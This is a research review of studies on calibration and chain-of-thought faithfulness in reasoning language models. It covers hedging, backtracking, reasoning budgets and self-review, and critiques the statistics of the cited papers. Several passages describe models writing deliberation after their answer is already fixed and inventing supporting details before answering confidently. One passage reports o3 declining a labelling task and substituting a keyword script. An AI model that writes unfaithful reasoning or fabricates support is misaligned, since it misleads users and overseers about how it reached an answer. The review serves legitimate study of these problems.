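> faithfulness of a step = 1 − |decisiveness − internal confidence|

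A language model scored decisiveness from 0 to 1. The researchers estimated internal confidence in three ways: from the model's hidden states, from its token probabilities, and from how often it wrote a consistent step when it continued again from the same point.

They also compared two small ordinary models with versions that had learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. On SuperGPQA, the imitators sounded far less sure, but their internal confidence hardly fell, and by some estimates it rose:

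| Model | Decisiveness | Confidence from hidden states | Confidence from token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Same model, trained on R1's reasoning | 0.58 | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Same model, trained on R1's reasoning | 0.46 | 0.89 | 0.79 |

The training had taught these models to sound cautious without lowering their internal confidence. Gani and colleagues compare expressed confidence with internal confidence, while Yoon and colleagues compare it with correctness, so their results don't necessarily conflict. Internal confidence may be far too high. QwQ-32B, a much larger model, answered only 47% of the SuperGPQA questions correctly, so a decisiveness score of 0.58 is probably closer to a 7-billion-parameter model's real accuracy than a score of 0.96, even though it matches the model's internal confidence less well.

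Prompts did little to close the gap between reasoning models' words and their internal confidence. In one prompt, Gani and colleagues told the models that they had good insight into their own confidence, an approach that had helped ordinary models in earlier work. Accuracy improved, but the average match hardly changed.

The size of the gap depends on how internal confidence is estimated. Across whole responses, decisiveness correlated at 0.63 with the estimate from token probabilities but only 0.10 with the estimate from repeated sampling. The first correlation may be high partly because token probabilities reflect the wording itself. Since the two estimates give such different results, it isn't clear that a model has a single internal confidence for its words to match.

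Experiments that intervene inside the model suggest a larger role for hedging and backtracking. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues, 2026) studied three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models on mathematics, science and general knowledge. About 87% of responses contained only one distinct answer, yet the models stated an answer about eight times on average before they finished. Most of the backtracking that followed an answer therefore led back to the same one. This is consistent with the Cleisthenes example, in which rechecking changed the model's confidence but not its answer.

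After each of these statements, the researchers had the model rate its confidence from 0 to 9. They then calculated the average difference in its internal activations between high and low ratings. Adding this difference to the activations made the model less likely to backtrack, and subtracting it made backtracking more likely. When they added it after the model gave an answer partway through its reasoning, the model restated the answer about four fewer times and used about 1,300 fewer tokens, with little effect on accuracy. So backtracking depends partly on the same internal signal as stated confidence. The two are still distinct, because a signal that Cheng and colleagues extracted from backtracking changed how often the models backtracked but barely changed their confidence ratings.

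The word that starts the backtracking seems to matter little. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Believe Your Model*, inserted a word into the reasoning of an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model whenever its average confidence over a reasoning step, calculated from token probabilities, dropped sharply. Average accuracy on five sets of hard problems was 67.1% with "wait", 66.8% with "Hmm" and 66.9% with "Alternatively", even though "Alternatively" invites a new approach and "wait" a second look. Because the researchers inserted the words during generation, they didn't test whether asking for them in a prompt has the same effect.

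Backtracking also appears to be more informative about a response as a whole than about the point where it occurs. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, to predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B while the models were still reasoning. Backtracking and sudden realisations occurred almost exclusively in responses where the probe's prediction shifted substantially at some point, but the shifts didn't consistently coincide with the backtracking.

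On easier questions that mostly require recall, the probes could often identify the final answer near the start, long before the text revealed it, while the models kept writing as if the answer were still undecided. On graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning and the probe's predictions moved towards the answer at about the same rate. A request for slow thinking may therefore produce a more faithful account on a hard question than on an easy one, where the model may write out its deliberation after the answer is already fixed.

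## Giving the model more room to think

Yoon and colleagues found that reasoning models' calibration mostly improved as they wrote, which suggests that a larger reasoning budget would improve it further. But Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, found that Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google reasoning model, became more overconfident when it had more tokens to think with. The findings conflict less than they seem to, partly because the two teams use "confidence" to mean different things.

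### Guessing how sure experts are

The main task uses reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science. Many sentences in these reports end with a rating such as "(medium confidence)", which reflects the strength of the evidence and how much experts agree. Lacombe and colleagues removed the ratings from 300 of these sentences and asked models to rate the confidence in each as low, medium, high or very high. In a second task, models sorted substances and exposures into the five groups that the International Agency for Research on Cancer uses, from "carcinogenic to humans" to "probably not carcinogenic".

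The researchers scored confidence in the climate statements as 0 for low, 1 for medium, 2 for high and 3 for very high, then compared the model's average with the experts'. The percentages they report seem to be relative to the experts' average. If the experts averaged 1.5 and the model 1.82, the model would be 21.3% overconfident.

The model is therefore predicting how confident the experts were, without reporting its confidence in that prediction. If it picks "high" where the experts wrote "medium", it counts as overconfident, even if it would have given "high" only a 30% chance of being right.

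Gemini 2.5 Flash was 6% overconfident on the climate statements with no reasoning and 21.3% overconfident with a reasoning budget of 384 tokens. On cancer hazards, its overconfidence rose from 15.6% with no reasoning to 35.6% with a budget of 320 tokens. Lacombe and colleagues conclude that overconfidence worsens with longer budgets, but both budgets are less than 2% of the 24,576-token maximum they tested.

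Accuracy also changed unevenly. On the climate statements, it was 41.7% without reasoning, peaked at 45.0% with a budget of 64 to 192 tokens, fell to 35.7% at 768, and returned to 41.7% at the maximum. The early gain was ten statements out of 300, which could easily be chance, but the later drop of 28 statements is harder to attribute to chance. On cancer hazards, accuracy fell from 66.9% to 62.4% as soon as the model began to reason, and was 62.2% at the maximum.

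The drop may be partly due to unfinished reasoning. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, found that Gemini 2.5 models often couldn't finish their reasoning on small budgets. The models' accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, rose by more than 6 points between 256 and 1,024 tokens, the same range in which Lacombe and colleagues saw their lowest accuracy. But unfinished reasoning doesn't explain everything, because it should have hurt accuracy most at the smallest budgets, where Lacombe and colleagues saw their highest accuracy.

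Scores on the climate task may also depend more on attention to wording than on judgement of evidence. When the researchers gave OpenAI's o3 the whole file of statements, it refused to label them one by one and eventually wrote a short script that looked for words such as "suggest" and "unlikely". The script scored 40.7%, one percentage point below Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning. A small language model trained on other IPCC sentences scored 53.7%, higher than any of the large models scored without a search engine.

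With web search, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 88.3% and the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro 89.3%. Lacombe and colleagues take this as evidence that access to information matters more than reasoning. But the IPCC's reports are online, with each statement's rating in brackets, so a model could find the statement and copy its rating without weighing any evidence.

### Committing to an answer early

Lacombe and colleagues suggest that long reasoning may add spurious or circular arguments. Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, turn a similar idea into a formal model. Given a question q, the language model first makes a guess h₀. It then writes each token R of its reasoning on the basis of the question, the guess and everything written so far:

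> h₀ ~ P(· | q), then Rₜ ~ P(· | q, h₀, R₁, …, Rₜ₋₁)

Because the model is continuing text that includes the guess, it is more likely to write sentences that support the guess than ones that contradict it, and each supporting sentence makes another more likely. The confidence it states at the end rises with the share of its reasoning that supports the guess, but the guess has already determined whether the answer is right.

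Suppose a model's first guess is right on 70 questions out of 100, and it keeps that guess however long it reasons. Its accuracy stays at 70%. If a short chain of thought leaves it 70% confident on average, its confidence matches its accuracy. If a long one leaves it 95% confident, it is overconfident by 25 percentage points.

This works only if the model sticks to its first guess, and Hiremath and Hiremath accept that real models sometimes don't. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) measured when three open reasoning models settled on an answer. They cut off each chain of thought after every sentence, made the model answer at once and recorded how probable its answer was. The probability usually jumped in a single sentence. Google's Gemma 4 often reached this point after 13% to 23% of its reasoning, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%.

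The text after the jump rarely affected the answer. On competition mathematics, the researchers changed 20% of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning. The answer stayed the same 95% of the time when the changes came after the jump, but only 61% of the time when they came before it. The later text still contained plenty of hedging and rechecking, so a reader could easily assume, wrongly, that the model was still deciding.

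Before the jump, gpt-oss-20b often seriously considered other answers, giving them an average probability of 0.69 before dropping them. So it did commit to an answer, but often not to its first guess. Scalena and colleagues also left out questions that a model could answer correctly without reasoning, and cases where reasoning barely raised its confidence in the correct answer. We can therefore learn little from their results about wrong answers, which are the source of overconfidence.

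*The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) examines wrong answers from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that answers questions about images. In 33.8% of its errors, the model favoured the wrong option by the midpoint of its reasoning and did not switch afterwards. In the other two-thirds, it settled on the wrong answer later, so early commitment is common but not the usual pattern.

Some decisions come even earlier. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, trained a probe on models' activations to predict whether they would call an external tool. In some cases the probe's prediction was correct before the model had written any reasoning. When the researchers reversed the decision by altering the activations, the model often argued for the new decision in its reasoning.

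Zhao, Hooi and Ng describe what looks like the same process in factual recall. They told most of their models to answer only when sure and otherwise to say "I don't know". In one high-effort response, gpt-oss-20b wrote that a researcher had received an honour "maybe in 2005", invented supporting details, became "fairly sure" and answered incorrectly. Raising this model's effort from low to high increased the share of SimpleQA questions it got wrong by 25 percentage points, and 95% of the new errors were on questions it had previously declined.

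They also report that with more effort, wrong answers on SimpleQA first appeared earlier in the reasoning, 17.2% of the way through instead of 45.7%. This is weaker evidence that the model committed early than it sounds, because the reasoning was more than eight times as long. Measured in tokens, the wrong answer first appeared roughly three times as far in, and the model still had most of its reasoning left in which to repeat it.

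### A test with trick questions

Hiremath and Hiremath tested their model on Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, using 47 trick questions. In one, a frog climbs 3 metres up a 10-metre wall each day and slides back 2 metres each night. It reaches the top on day 8, but the tempting answer is 10. They used four prompts, which respectively asked for no reasoning, two or three sentences, a structured solution, and a full solution that explores several approaches and checks the work. They call these reasoning budgets, but the prompts also change the style, and the last is close to a request for slow thinking.

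The table shows their results. Average confidence is the sum of the reported accuracy and overconfidence.

| Reasoning requested | Accuracy | Average confidence | Overconfidence | Reported ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1% | 95.4% | 0.493 | 0.044 |
| Light | 73.2% | 98.1% | 0.249 | 0.104 |
| Medium | 65.3% | 98.9% | 0.336 | 0.050 |
| Heavy | 73.9% | 98.4% | 0.245 | 0.015 |

The last two columns can't both be right. In ECE, gaps in opposite directions don't cancel out, as they can in the overall overconfidence figure:

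> ECE = Σₘ wₘ |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)| ≥ |Σₘ wₘ (acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ))| = |accuracy − average confidence|

Here wₘ is the share of answers in bin m. With heavy reasoning, the ECE must therefore be at least 0.245, about 17 times the reported 0.015. The reported ECE is below its minimum possible value in every row, and also in the one result for a larger Llama model. Perhaps the two columns come from different sets of responses, or one of the calculations is wrong.

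Neither column supports the claim in the paper's subtitle that reasoning budgets "induce overconfidence". Both the reported ECE and the overconfidence are lowest with heavy reasoning, where overconfidence is half its level without reasoning. From no reasoning to heavy reasoning, average confidence rose by only 3 points, while accuracy rose by 28.

The data are thin in any case, because only 574 of 1,368 responses (42%) contained a usable answer and confidence. Hiremath and Hiremath acknowledge that a model may be more likely to leave out its confidence when it is unsure, which would make the remaining responses look overconfident. The model also gave the same wrong answer to a logic question with no reasoning and with light reasoning, which they treat as a sign of early commitment. But those were separate attempts, so the second couldn't have been continuing the first. The formal model is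 still a useful hypothesis, but this experiment provides little evidence for it.

### Estimating measured quantities

A stronger test is to ask models for ranges instead of single probabilities. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models 400 questions about population statistics, such as what percentage of Germans are extremely conscientious. For each question, the models gave an estimate and a range that should contain the true value 95% of the time. The researchers also varied the reasoning effort for nine of the models.

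The ranges contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time, depending on the model and its effort setting. More effort made the ranges somewhat wider but had no significant effect on how often they contained the true value. The two models without a reasoning mode were about as overconfident as the rest, which suggests that long reasoning isn't the cause of the overconfidence.

Some models became more accurate with more room to think. GPT-5.2's typical error fell from 70.6% of the true value at low effort to 39.0% at medium, with little further change at high. At low effort, DeepSeek's reasoning model ran out of tokens and gave no usable answer to 88.8% of the questions. The few it finished were probably the easy ones, so the rise in its error from 5.9% to 24.2% with more effort may not mean it got worse. Comparisons between token budgets need to count such failures, or a small budget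 can look better than it is.

Hobor and colleagues corrected the overconfidence afterwards by using questions with known answers to work out how much to widen each model's ranges. They say the ranges had to grow two to five times, but by their formula it was four to ten times, because they apply the correction on both sides of the estimate.

Web search made these estimates worse overall, though it helped greatly on the climate task. A search could return the IPCC's ratings directly, but these questions were about statistics that the researchers had calculated from raw data and that didn't appear word for word in published sources.

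### Sampling many chains of thought

Another way to spend more tokens is to have the model answer the same question several times and take the most common answer. Mehta (2026), in *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, tested how this affects faithfulness on 100 school arithmetic problems. The method was a simple form of early answering. The model also had to answer with no reasoning, and a chain of thought counted as faithful if it led to a different answer. These are the shares of chains that passed:

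| Model | 1 chain | 5 chains | 20 chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 54.0% | 51.0% | 49.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27.0% | 89.1% | 66.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 44.0% | 47.6% | 54.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 26.0% | 21.2% | 21.7% |

Claude writes each chain separately, with the same prompt and settings and no information about how many others there will be. The number of chains therefore can't affect what happens inside any one of them, and the figures in each row should differ only by chance. This contradicts Mehta's suggestion that Claude overthinks when it has to produce several chains, and so abandons correct first instincts.

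Claude's jump is far too large to be due to chance and probably comes from a fault in the experiment. Its accuracy with 5 and 20 chains was 74.3%, which isn't a possible score on 100 problems, so some results were apparently missing. If some of the requests for a direct answer also failed, and the software counted the blanks as different answers, the score would rise like this. Checking the raw responses would show whether that happened.

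Another weakness of the score is that it mostly reflects how hard the problems are to solve without written reasoning. DeepSeek-V3.2 got 98% of them right with a single chain, so its score of 44% mainly means that it got about that share wrong without writing anything down. A chain also counts as faithful if it leads the model from a correct direct answer to a wrong one.

Voting can raise or lower accuracy. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 78% to 90% with five chains. In one of Mehta's examples, someone who earns $12 an hour works for 50 minutes. The single chain gave the right answer, $10, but three of the five chains gave $12, so the vote produced the wrong answer. Voting also creates a problem for anyone reading the reasoning, because the final answer depends on a count across all the chains, which no single chain describes.

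### Why the calibration results conflict

Differences in the kind or amount of reasoning, the task, or the standard of comparison could explain why Lacombe and colleagues' results conflict with those of Yoon and colleagues.

Yoon and colleagues think the kind of reasoning matters more than the amount, because forcing reasoning models to continue didn't reliably help. *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026) also found no consistent link between the length of reasoning and confidence. The effect was close to zero for most models, and its direction varied. However, it isn't clear that the models Yoon's team studied reasoned differently from those Lacombe's team studied. Lacombe and colleagues found that Gemini became more overconfident when it went from no reasoning to a few hundred tokens, but turning on Qwen3's thinking mode, a similar change, made that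 model better calibrated. A few hundred tokens may be enough to build a case for an answer but not to consider the alternatives.

The tasks differ too, since Yoon and colleagues traced the improvement on factual questions and Lacombe and colleagues asked for expert judgements. But this difference doesn't predict whether longer reasoning will help. On factual questions, gpt-oss-20b gave more wrong answers when it reasoned for longer, while Grok-3 mini and R1-Distill-Qwen-14B gave fewer, mostly because they declined more often. What the model knows may matter more than the type of task. TriviaQA asks about fairly well-known facts, so considering alternatives can bring up something useful, whereas on SimpleQA a model may have nothing to recall and invent support instead.

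The difference in standards seems the best explanation for this conflict. Yoon and colleagues tested whether a model's confidence in its own answer matched how often it was right, while Lacombe and colleagues tested whether its ratings of climate statements matched the experts'. A longer chain of thought could lead a model to rate a statement as better supported without making it more confident that it has guessed the experts' rating correctly. Both findings could then be true of the same model. The difference in standards doesn't explain every worrying result, however, because Mei and colleagues used correctness as the standard and found that confidence in wrong answers grew with reasoning effort.

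Researchers could separate these explanations by giving an open reasoning model both trivia questions and climate statements under two prompts, one asking for slow thinking and the other for a single line of argument. They would run each prompt at several lengths, match the two styles for length, and count unfinished responses separately. After each answer, including each guess at the experts' rating, the model would give a probability that it was right.

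If the kind of reasoning matters, slow thinking should have the lower ECE at equal length. If the amount of reasoning matters, ECE should rise with length under both prompts. If the task matters, ECE should rise with length only on the climate statements. If the conflict comes from the standard, the model's climate ratings should rise above the experts' as it reasons longer, while the probability it gives of having matched them should stay as accurate as before.

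## Asking the model to review its own answer

Reasoning models often backtrack within a single chain of thought, but a prompt can also ask for a separate review once the answer is finished. The review may produce a new answer or revise only the stated confidence. Mei and colleagues tested the second kind of review by giving reasoning models their own earlier reasoning and asking them to find its flaws. Calibration improved for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 but worsened for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

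### Prompt styles before and after reasoning models

Researchers hoped reflection could cure overconfidence even before reasoning models existed. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-and-Reflection (FaR) Improves Confidence Calibration of Large Language Models*, started from a finding in psychology that people are less overconfident when they gather several facts before they reason. With their FaR prompt, a model asked what Jamaican people speak first lists relevant facts about English and Jamaican Creole. It then names sources for those facts, reasons over them and answers "English and Creole". This is a forerunner of asking a model to review its own answer, since the reflection comes before the answer is given.

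They compared FaR with other styles on GPT-3, using questions that needed either reasoning or knowledge:

| Style | ECE |
|---|---|
| Answer directly | 0.303 |
| Generate some knowledge, then answer | 0.330 |
| Think step by step | 0.296 |
| Answer subquestions together, then the question | 0.260 |
| Vote over ten answers | 0.347 |
| Imagine several experts discussing the question | 0.330 |
| FaR | 0.228 |

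Each figure averages the errors from two estimates of confidence, the token probabilities and the probability of "True" when the prompt asks whether the answer is right. Zhao and colleagues left out the third kind they tried, stated confidence, because it was the worst calibrated. The errors published for the two estimates imply a mean of 0.343 across the eight baseline prompts, but the published averages for those prompts have a mean of 0.300. This discrepancy is larger than some of the differences between styles.

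It is also unclear which step of FaR helps. Listing facts alone gave an ECE of 0.264. Adding only the sources raised it to 0.295 and adding only the reflection to 0.284, but adding both lowered it to 0.228. Nobody checked whether the sources were real. The researchers sampled at a high temperature of 1.2, so some of this pattern may be noise.

FaR made GPT-3 express more doubts, such as "there is not yet sufficient evidence to answer". With FaR, answers that included a doubt were right 25% of the time, and answers that didn't were right 67% of the time. With step-by-step prompting, the figures were 60.2% and 69.9%. Doubts therefore seem to be a much better warning of a wrong answer with FaR, though part of the difference comes from the scoring, which required an exact match with the answer key. A response that it is "not possible to answer" a yes-or-no question could never count as correct.

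Prompt styles mattered less when Mei and colleagues tried four templates on reasoning models. They tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking on school science (ARC-Challenge), MMLU, StrategyQA, GPQA and SimpleQA. The templates were:

- *Basic*: give an answer and a confidence between 0 and 100.
- *Step by step*: analyse the question step by step, then do the same.
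- *Multi-step*: break the problem into steps and give a confidence for each, then a final answer and confidence.
- *Top-K*: give the five best guesses with a confidence for each, then a final answer and confidence.

On average, the choice of template made little difference to accuracy or calibration. Mei and colleagues explain that these models reason without being prompted to. But the effects differed between models. The top-K template lowered calibration error for three of them, while Claude became less accurate and worse calibrated with it. The wording of the prompts may also have limited the effect of some templates. The example prompt for SimpleQA includes an instruction to analyse the question step by step, followed by an instruction to "only provide your final answer" and a number.

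The models usually stated more than 85% confidence with every template, even when their answers were wrong. Their calibration therefore depended mostly on how hard the questions were. All four models scored above 90% on ARC-Challenge and MMLU, so their confidence there was roughly right. They scored below 40% on SimpleQA, where their confidence was far too high.

### More effort and more confidence in wrong answers

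The second experiment varied the reasoning budget for Claude and o3-mini, the two models that allowed enough control over it. Raising effort from low to high on GPQA increased average accuracy by 10.8% and lowered the ECE by 5.5%. On SimpleQA, accuracy rose only slightly, and the ECE rose by more. Calibration improved with effort when averaged over all five datasets. The paper's headline claim that models "become even more overconfident with deeper reasoning" therefore applies mainly where the extra reasoning did little to improve accuracy.

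Mei and colleagues selected the questions that a model had answered wrongly at every level of reasoning effort. Accuracy on these questions is zero, so the expected calibration error equals the model's average confidence. Raising the effort from low to high increased average confidence in these wrong answers by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude.

Higher confidence in wrong answers is a bad sign for anyone who reads the model's confidence as a probability. But confidence may still be just as useful for deciding which answers to check, because confidence in correct answers may have risen by as much or more. The paper doesn't report the AUROC for each effort level, which we would need to tell whether it is.

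When the model chooses how long to reason, a long chain of thought can still be a sign that the answer is more likely to be wrong. *Thinking Out Loud* tested eight models at a fixed budget and found that longer chains on science questions went with lower accuracy and lower confidence. Hard questions probably cause all three. Raising the effort setting lengthens the reasoning without making the question harder, so there is no reason to expect confidence to fall in the same way.

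### Three strengths of review

For the third experiment, Mei and colleagues gave the reasoning and answer from the first pass to a fresh session of the same model. The prompt attributed them to "the first model". It asked only for a confidence in the existing answer, because a model that is free to change its answer may waver between options. The review came in three strengths:

| Strength | Instruction | First confidence shown? |
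|---|---|---|
| Low | "think about the reasoning trace" | Yes |
| Medium | "identify the flaws in the reasoning trace" | Yes |
| High | "identify the flaws in the reasoning trace" | No |

The test used the three harder sets, GPQA, StrategyQA and SimpleQA, and left out Gemini. On average across the other three models, low-strength review slightly raised the ECE, medium-strength review lowered it on all three sets, and high-strength review lowered it on GPQA and SimpleQA but not StrategyQA. The improvements came from o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 and were largest on SimpleQA. Claude, which had been the best calibrated model overall, became more overconfident, and the share of its answers with 90% to 95% confidence nearly doubled.

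A GPQA chemistry question that asks for the products of two reactions shows how differently the reviews went. According to the answer key, o3-mini got both products wrong and Claude got the second one wrong.

| Model | First confidence | After low | After medium | After high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 95% | 95% | 75% | 80% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90% | 95% | 95% | 95% |

o3-mini's medium-strength review criticized the reasoning for skipping steps and lacking depth, but still described both products as plausible. The model's confidence moved in the right direction even though the review found neither mistake. Claude's reviews repeated the original argument, including the faulty part, and reported no significant flaws. A model that accepts a false step the first time will often accept it again on review, and may then treat its own agreement as confirmation.

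The o3-mini case suggests that asking a model for "the flaws" might lower its confidence whether or not there are any. A general drop in confidence would improve the ECE of a very overconfident model. Suppose a model is right on 30% of a hard set and always states 90% confidence. If a review lowers every confidence by 15 points, the ECE falls from 0.60 to 0.45. On an easier set, where the model is right 80% of the time and always states 85%, the same review raises the ECE from 0.05 to 0.10. In both cases the AUROC stays at 0.5, because the review lowers confidence equally on right and wrong answers.

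The high-strength review helped most on SimpleQA and slightly hurt on StrategyQA, which fits this pattern. These results would also fit a review that finds real errors, since the model makes more errors on SimpleQA. A useful control would give the model a correct answer and a wrong answer to the same question, and check whether its confidence falls further for the wrong one.

### Reviews by ordinary and reasoning models

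*Thinking Out Loud* also tested a second pass, with a prompt closer to the low-strength one. It asked the model to "reflect on the following problem and solution" and give a confidence, and it didn't mention flaws. The eight models came from three size groups. Each group had an ordinary model and a reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning, and the two smaller groups also had a distilled model. These are the ECEs on two sets of factual questions:

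| Model | Type | SimpleQA, one pass | SimpleQA, review | FreshQA, one pass | FreshQA, review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | Ordinary | 0.625 | 0.515 | 0.436 | 0.287 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Distilled | 0.719 | 0.738 | 0.523 | 0.477 |
| DeepCoder-14B | Reinforcement learning | 0.705 | 0.734 | 0.514 | 0.465 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Ordinary | 0.623 | 0.506 | 0.438 | 0.389 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Distilled | 0.702 | 0.725 | 0.483 | 0.439 |
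| Skywork-32B | Reinforcement learning | 0.624 | 0.656 | 0.442 | 0.370 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Ordinary | 0.515 | 0.500 | 0.356 | 0.338 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reinforcement learning | 0.324 | 0.551 | 0.301 | 0.324 |

On SimpleQA, the review made all five reasoning models worse and all three ordinary models better. On FreshQA, it helped every model except DeepSeek-R1. *Thinking Out Loud* suggests that the two datasets' results may differ because FreshQA includes questions with false premises, or because the datasets differ in difficulty. A model can notice a false premise when it reviews its answer, but reviewing won't give it an obscure fact it never learned.

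Ordinary and reasoning models differ in the same way on the other four sets, which cover mathematics, science and logic. Across all six sets, the review lowered the ECE in 15 of 18 cases for ordinary models, 7 of 12 for distilled ones and 4 of 18 for those trained by reinforcement learning. Perhaps models that already check their work in the first pass gain less from a second. They may also have already written a long argument for their answer before the review begins.

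DeepSeek-R1's calibration on SimpleQA worsened here, with ECE rising from 0.324 to 0.551, whereas Mei and colleagues found that reviews improved its calibration, especially on SimpleQA. The wording of the review prompts may explain the conflict. Mei and colleagues saw larger improvements when the prompt told the model to find flaws, and their neutral prompt also raised the average ECE on SimpleQA.

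*Thinking Out Loud* concludes that training and model size matter more than the prompt. On GPQA, Qwen2.5-32B had an ECE between 0.38 and 0.41 with all three prompts tested, and Skywork-32B stayed between 0.17 and 0.21. Competition mathematics was a large exception. There, a review cut Qwen2.5-32B's ECE from 0.752 to 0.289, close to the 0.240 that its distilled counterpart had in one pass. Qwen2.5-32B got only about 10% of those problems right, so lowering its confidence on every answer would have greatly reduced its ECE.

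Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, measured whether a model's review of its own answer separates right answers from wrong ones. Five small open models answered multiple-choice questions and then judged whether each answer was correct. Phalod took the probability of the word "True" as the model's confidence and compared it with the probability the model had originally given the answer, adjusted for length, which is available without a review.

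On ARC-Challenge, the review raised Qwen2.5-7B's AUROC from 0.555 to 0.886, so a review can do much more than lower every confidence. The gain on TruthfulQA was smaller, from 0.593 to 0.667. On the same benchmark, a distilled DeepSeek model's AUROC fell from 0.614 to 0.494 with the review, which is about chance level. The model had to judge the answer in one word without reasoning first, and Lewis-Lim and colleagues found that distilled models do badly when they can't reason. Phalod also found that on TruthfulQA the original probability, without the length adjustment, was often a better guide than the review, and it requires no extra computation.

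### Presenting the answer as someone else's

In a chat, a model usually reviews an answer that appears in its own earlier turn. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested whether this affects the model's confidence. They gave six open models a question and an answer, presented either as the model's own response or as part of the user's message, and asked how confident the model was in the answer. On MMLU, presenting the answer as the model's own raised confidence by an average of 15.8 percentage points when confidence was measured as the probability of "True", 18.1 when the model gave a percentage, and 26.8 when it chose from a scale from "very low" to "very high".

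The effect of up to 26% reported in the paper's summary is an average over models. On the verbal scale, the gap was 46.1 points for Qwen3-30B and 2.5 for Llama-3.1-70B. GPT-5.2 showed the same bias, with gaps between 7.6 and 22.2 points. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues therefore recommend presenting the model's answer as the user's before asking the model how confident it is in that answer. They point out that sycophancy would have had the opposite effect, making models more confident in the user's answer.

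This advice may help less in practice than in the experiment, which presented each of the four options in turn as the model's answer, whether or not the model had chosen it. Three-quarters of the answers were therefore wrong, and almost any loss of confidence improved calibration. Moving the answer to the user's message lowered average confidence by 18.1 points and the ECE by 0.179 when the models gave percentages, and by 26.8 points and 0.261 when they used the verbal scale. Nearly all of the improvement could have come from lower confidence in right and wrong answers alike.

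A model's real answers are right much more often than one time in four. If a model is right 80% of the time and always states 90%, taking off 18 points leaves it at 72%, and its ECE falls only from 0.10 to 0.08. The bias was still strong enough to make the models' confidences incoherent. The four options exclude each other, so the confidences should add up to 100%, but the totals averaged between 198% and 315% for the models' own answers, depending on how the researchers asked, and between 135% and 243% for the user's.

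Mei and colleagues had already removed this cue by using a fresh session and attributing the answer to "the first model". Claude still became more confident, so ownership can't be the only source of overconfidence in reviews.

### Rewriting without criticism

When a model can change its answer during a review, any improvement may not come from the criticism. *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Sun, 2026) compared several ways of having Llama-3-8B take a second pass at its answers to 200 TruthfulQA questions. A larger Llama model judged whether each answer was both truthful and informative.

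| Method | Answers that passed |
|---|---|
| Answer directly | 61.0% |
| Answer, criticise, revise | 73.5% |
| Answer, rewrite without criticism | 73.5% |
| Reason step by step, one pass | 73.0% |
| Answer, then explain | 59.5% |

Rewriting without criticism did as well as criticising and revising, and one pass of step-by-step reasoning nearly matched both. A gain over the first answer is therefore poor evidence that the model found its mistakes, since a second attempt may be enough to produce it. With only 200 questions, the experiment could have missed a difference of several points, so it doesn't prove that criticism is useless.

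Some of the gain may not reflect greater truthfulness either. In a larger test with a different review prompt and all 817 questions, the share of answers that passed rose by 3.1 percentage points. But the first answers had a limit of 128 tokens, while the revisions had 256. Of the first answers, 595 stopped mid-sentence, compared with 99 of the revisions, so the second pass often just finished the answer.

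The verdict also depended on the judge. Sun had two other models score the same 817 pairs of answers. Alibaba's Qwen-235B found a gain of 2.7 points and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a loss of 3.9. The disagreement was almost entirely about revisions that were longer than the original answer:

| Judge | All revisions | Longer revisions | Shorter revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | +3.1 | +7.1 | −1.0 |
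| Qwen-235B | +2.7 | +4.2 | +1.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | −3.9 | −7.4 | 0.0 |

Sun suggests that a longer answer contains more claims and that a strict judge fails it if any of them is false. Without human labels, we can't tell which judge was right. The newer judges didn't rescore the 200-question comparison, so the tie between rewriting and criticising depends on the judge that scored long revisions most favourably.

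### Solving and rating in one response

Asking a model to review its answer separates answering from judging confidence. Miao and Ungar (2026) argue for this separation in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, based on models' internal activations. They prompted models to solve a mathematics problem, to say how confident they were that they could solve it, or to do both in one response.

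From the activations they calculated two directions. The confidence direction **c** is the average activation when the model states high confidence minus the average when it states low confidence. The accuracy direction **a** is the same difference between problems it tends to get right and problems it tends to get wrong. They then compared the two:

> cosine similarity = (**c** · **a**) ÷ (|**c**| × |**a**|)

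A value of 1 means the directions are the same, 0 that they are unrelated and −1 that they are opposite. For the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the similarity reached +0.26 when the prompt asked only for confidence and −0.63 with the joint prompt. Miao and Ungar call this the "reasoning contamination effect", by which they mean that solving a problem disrupts the model's judgement of how likely it is to be right.

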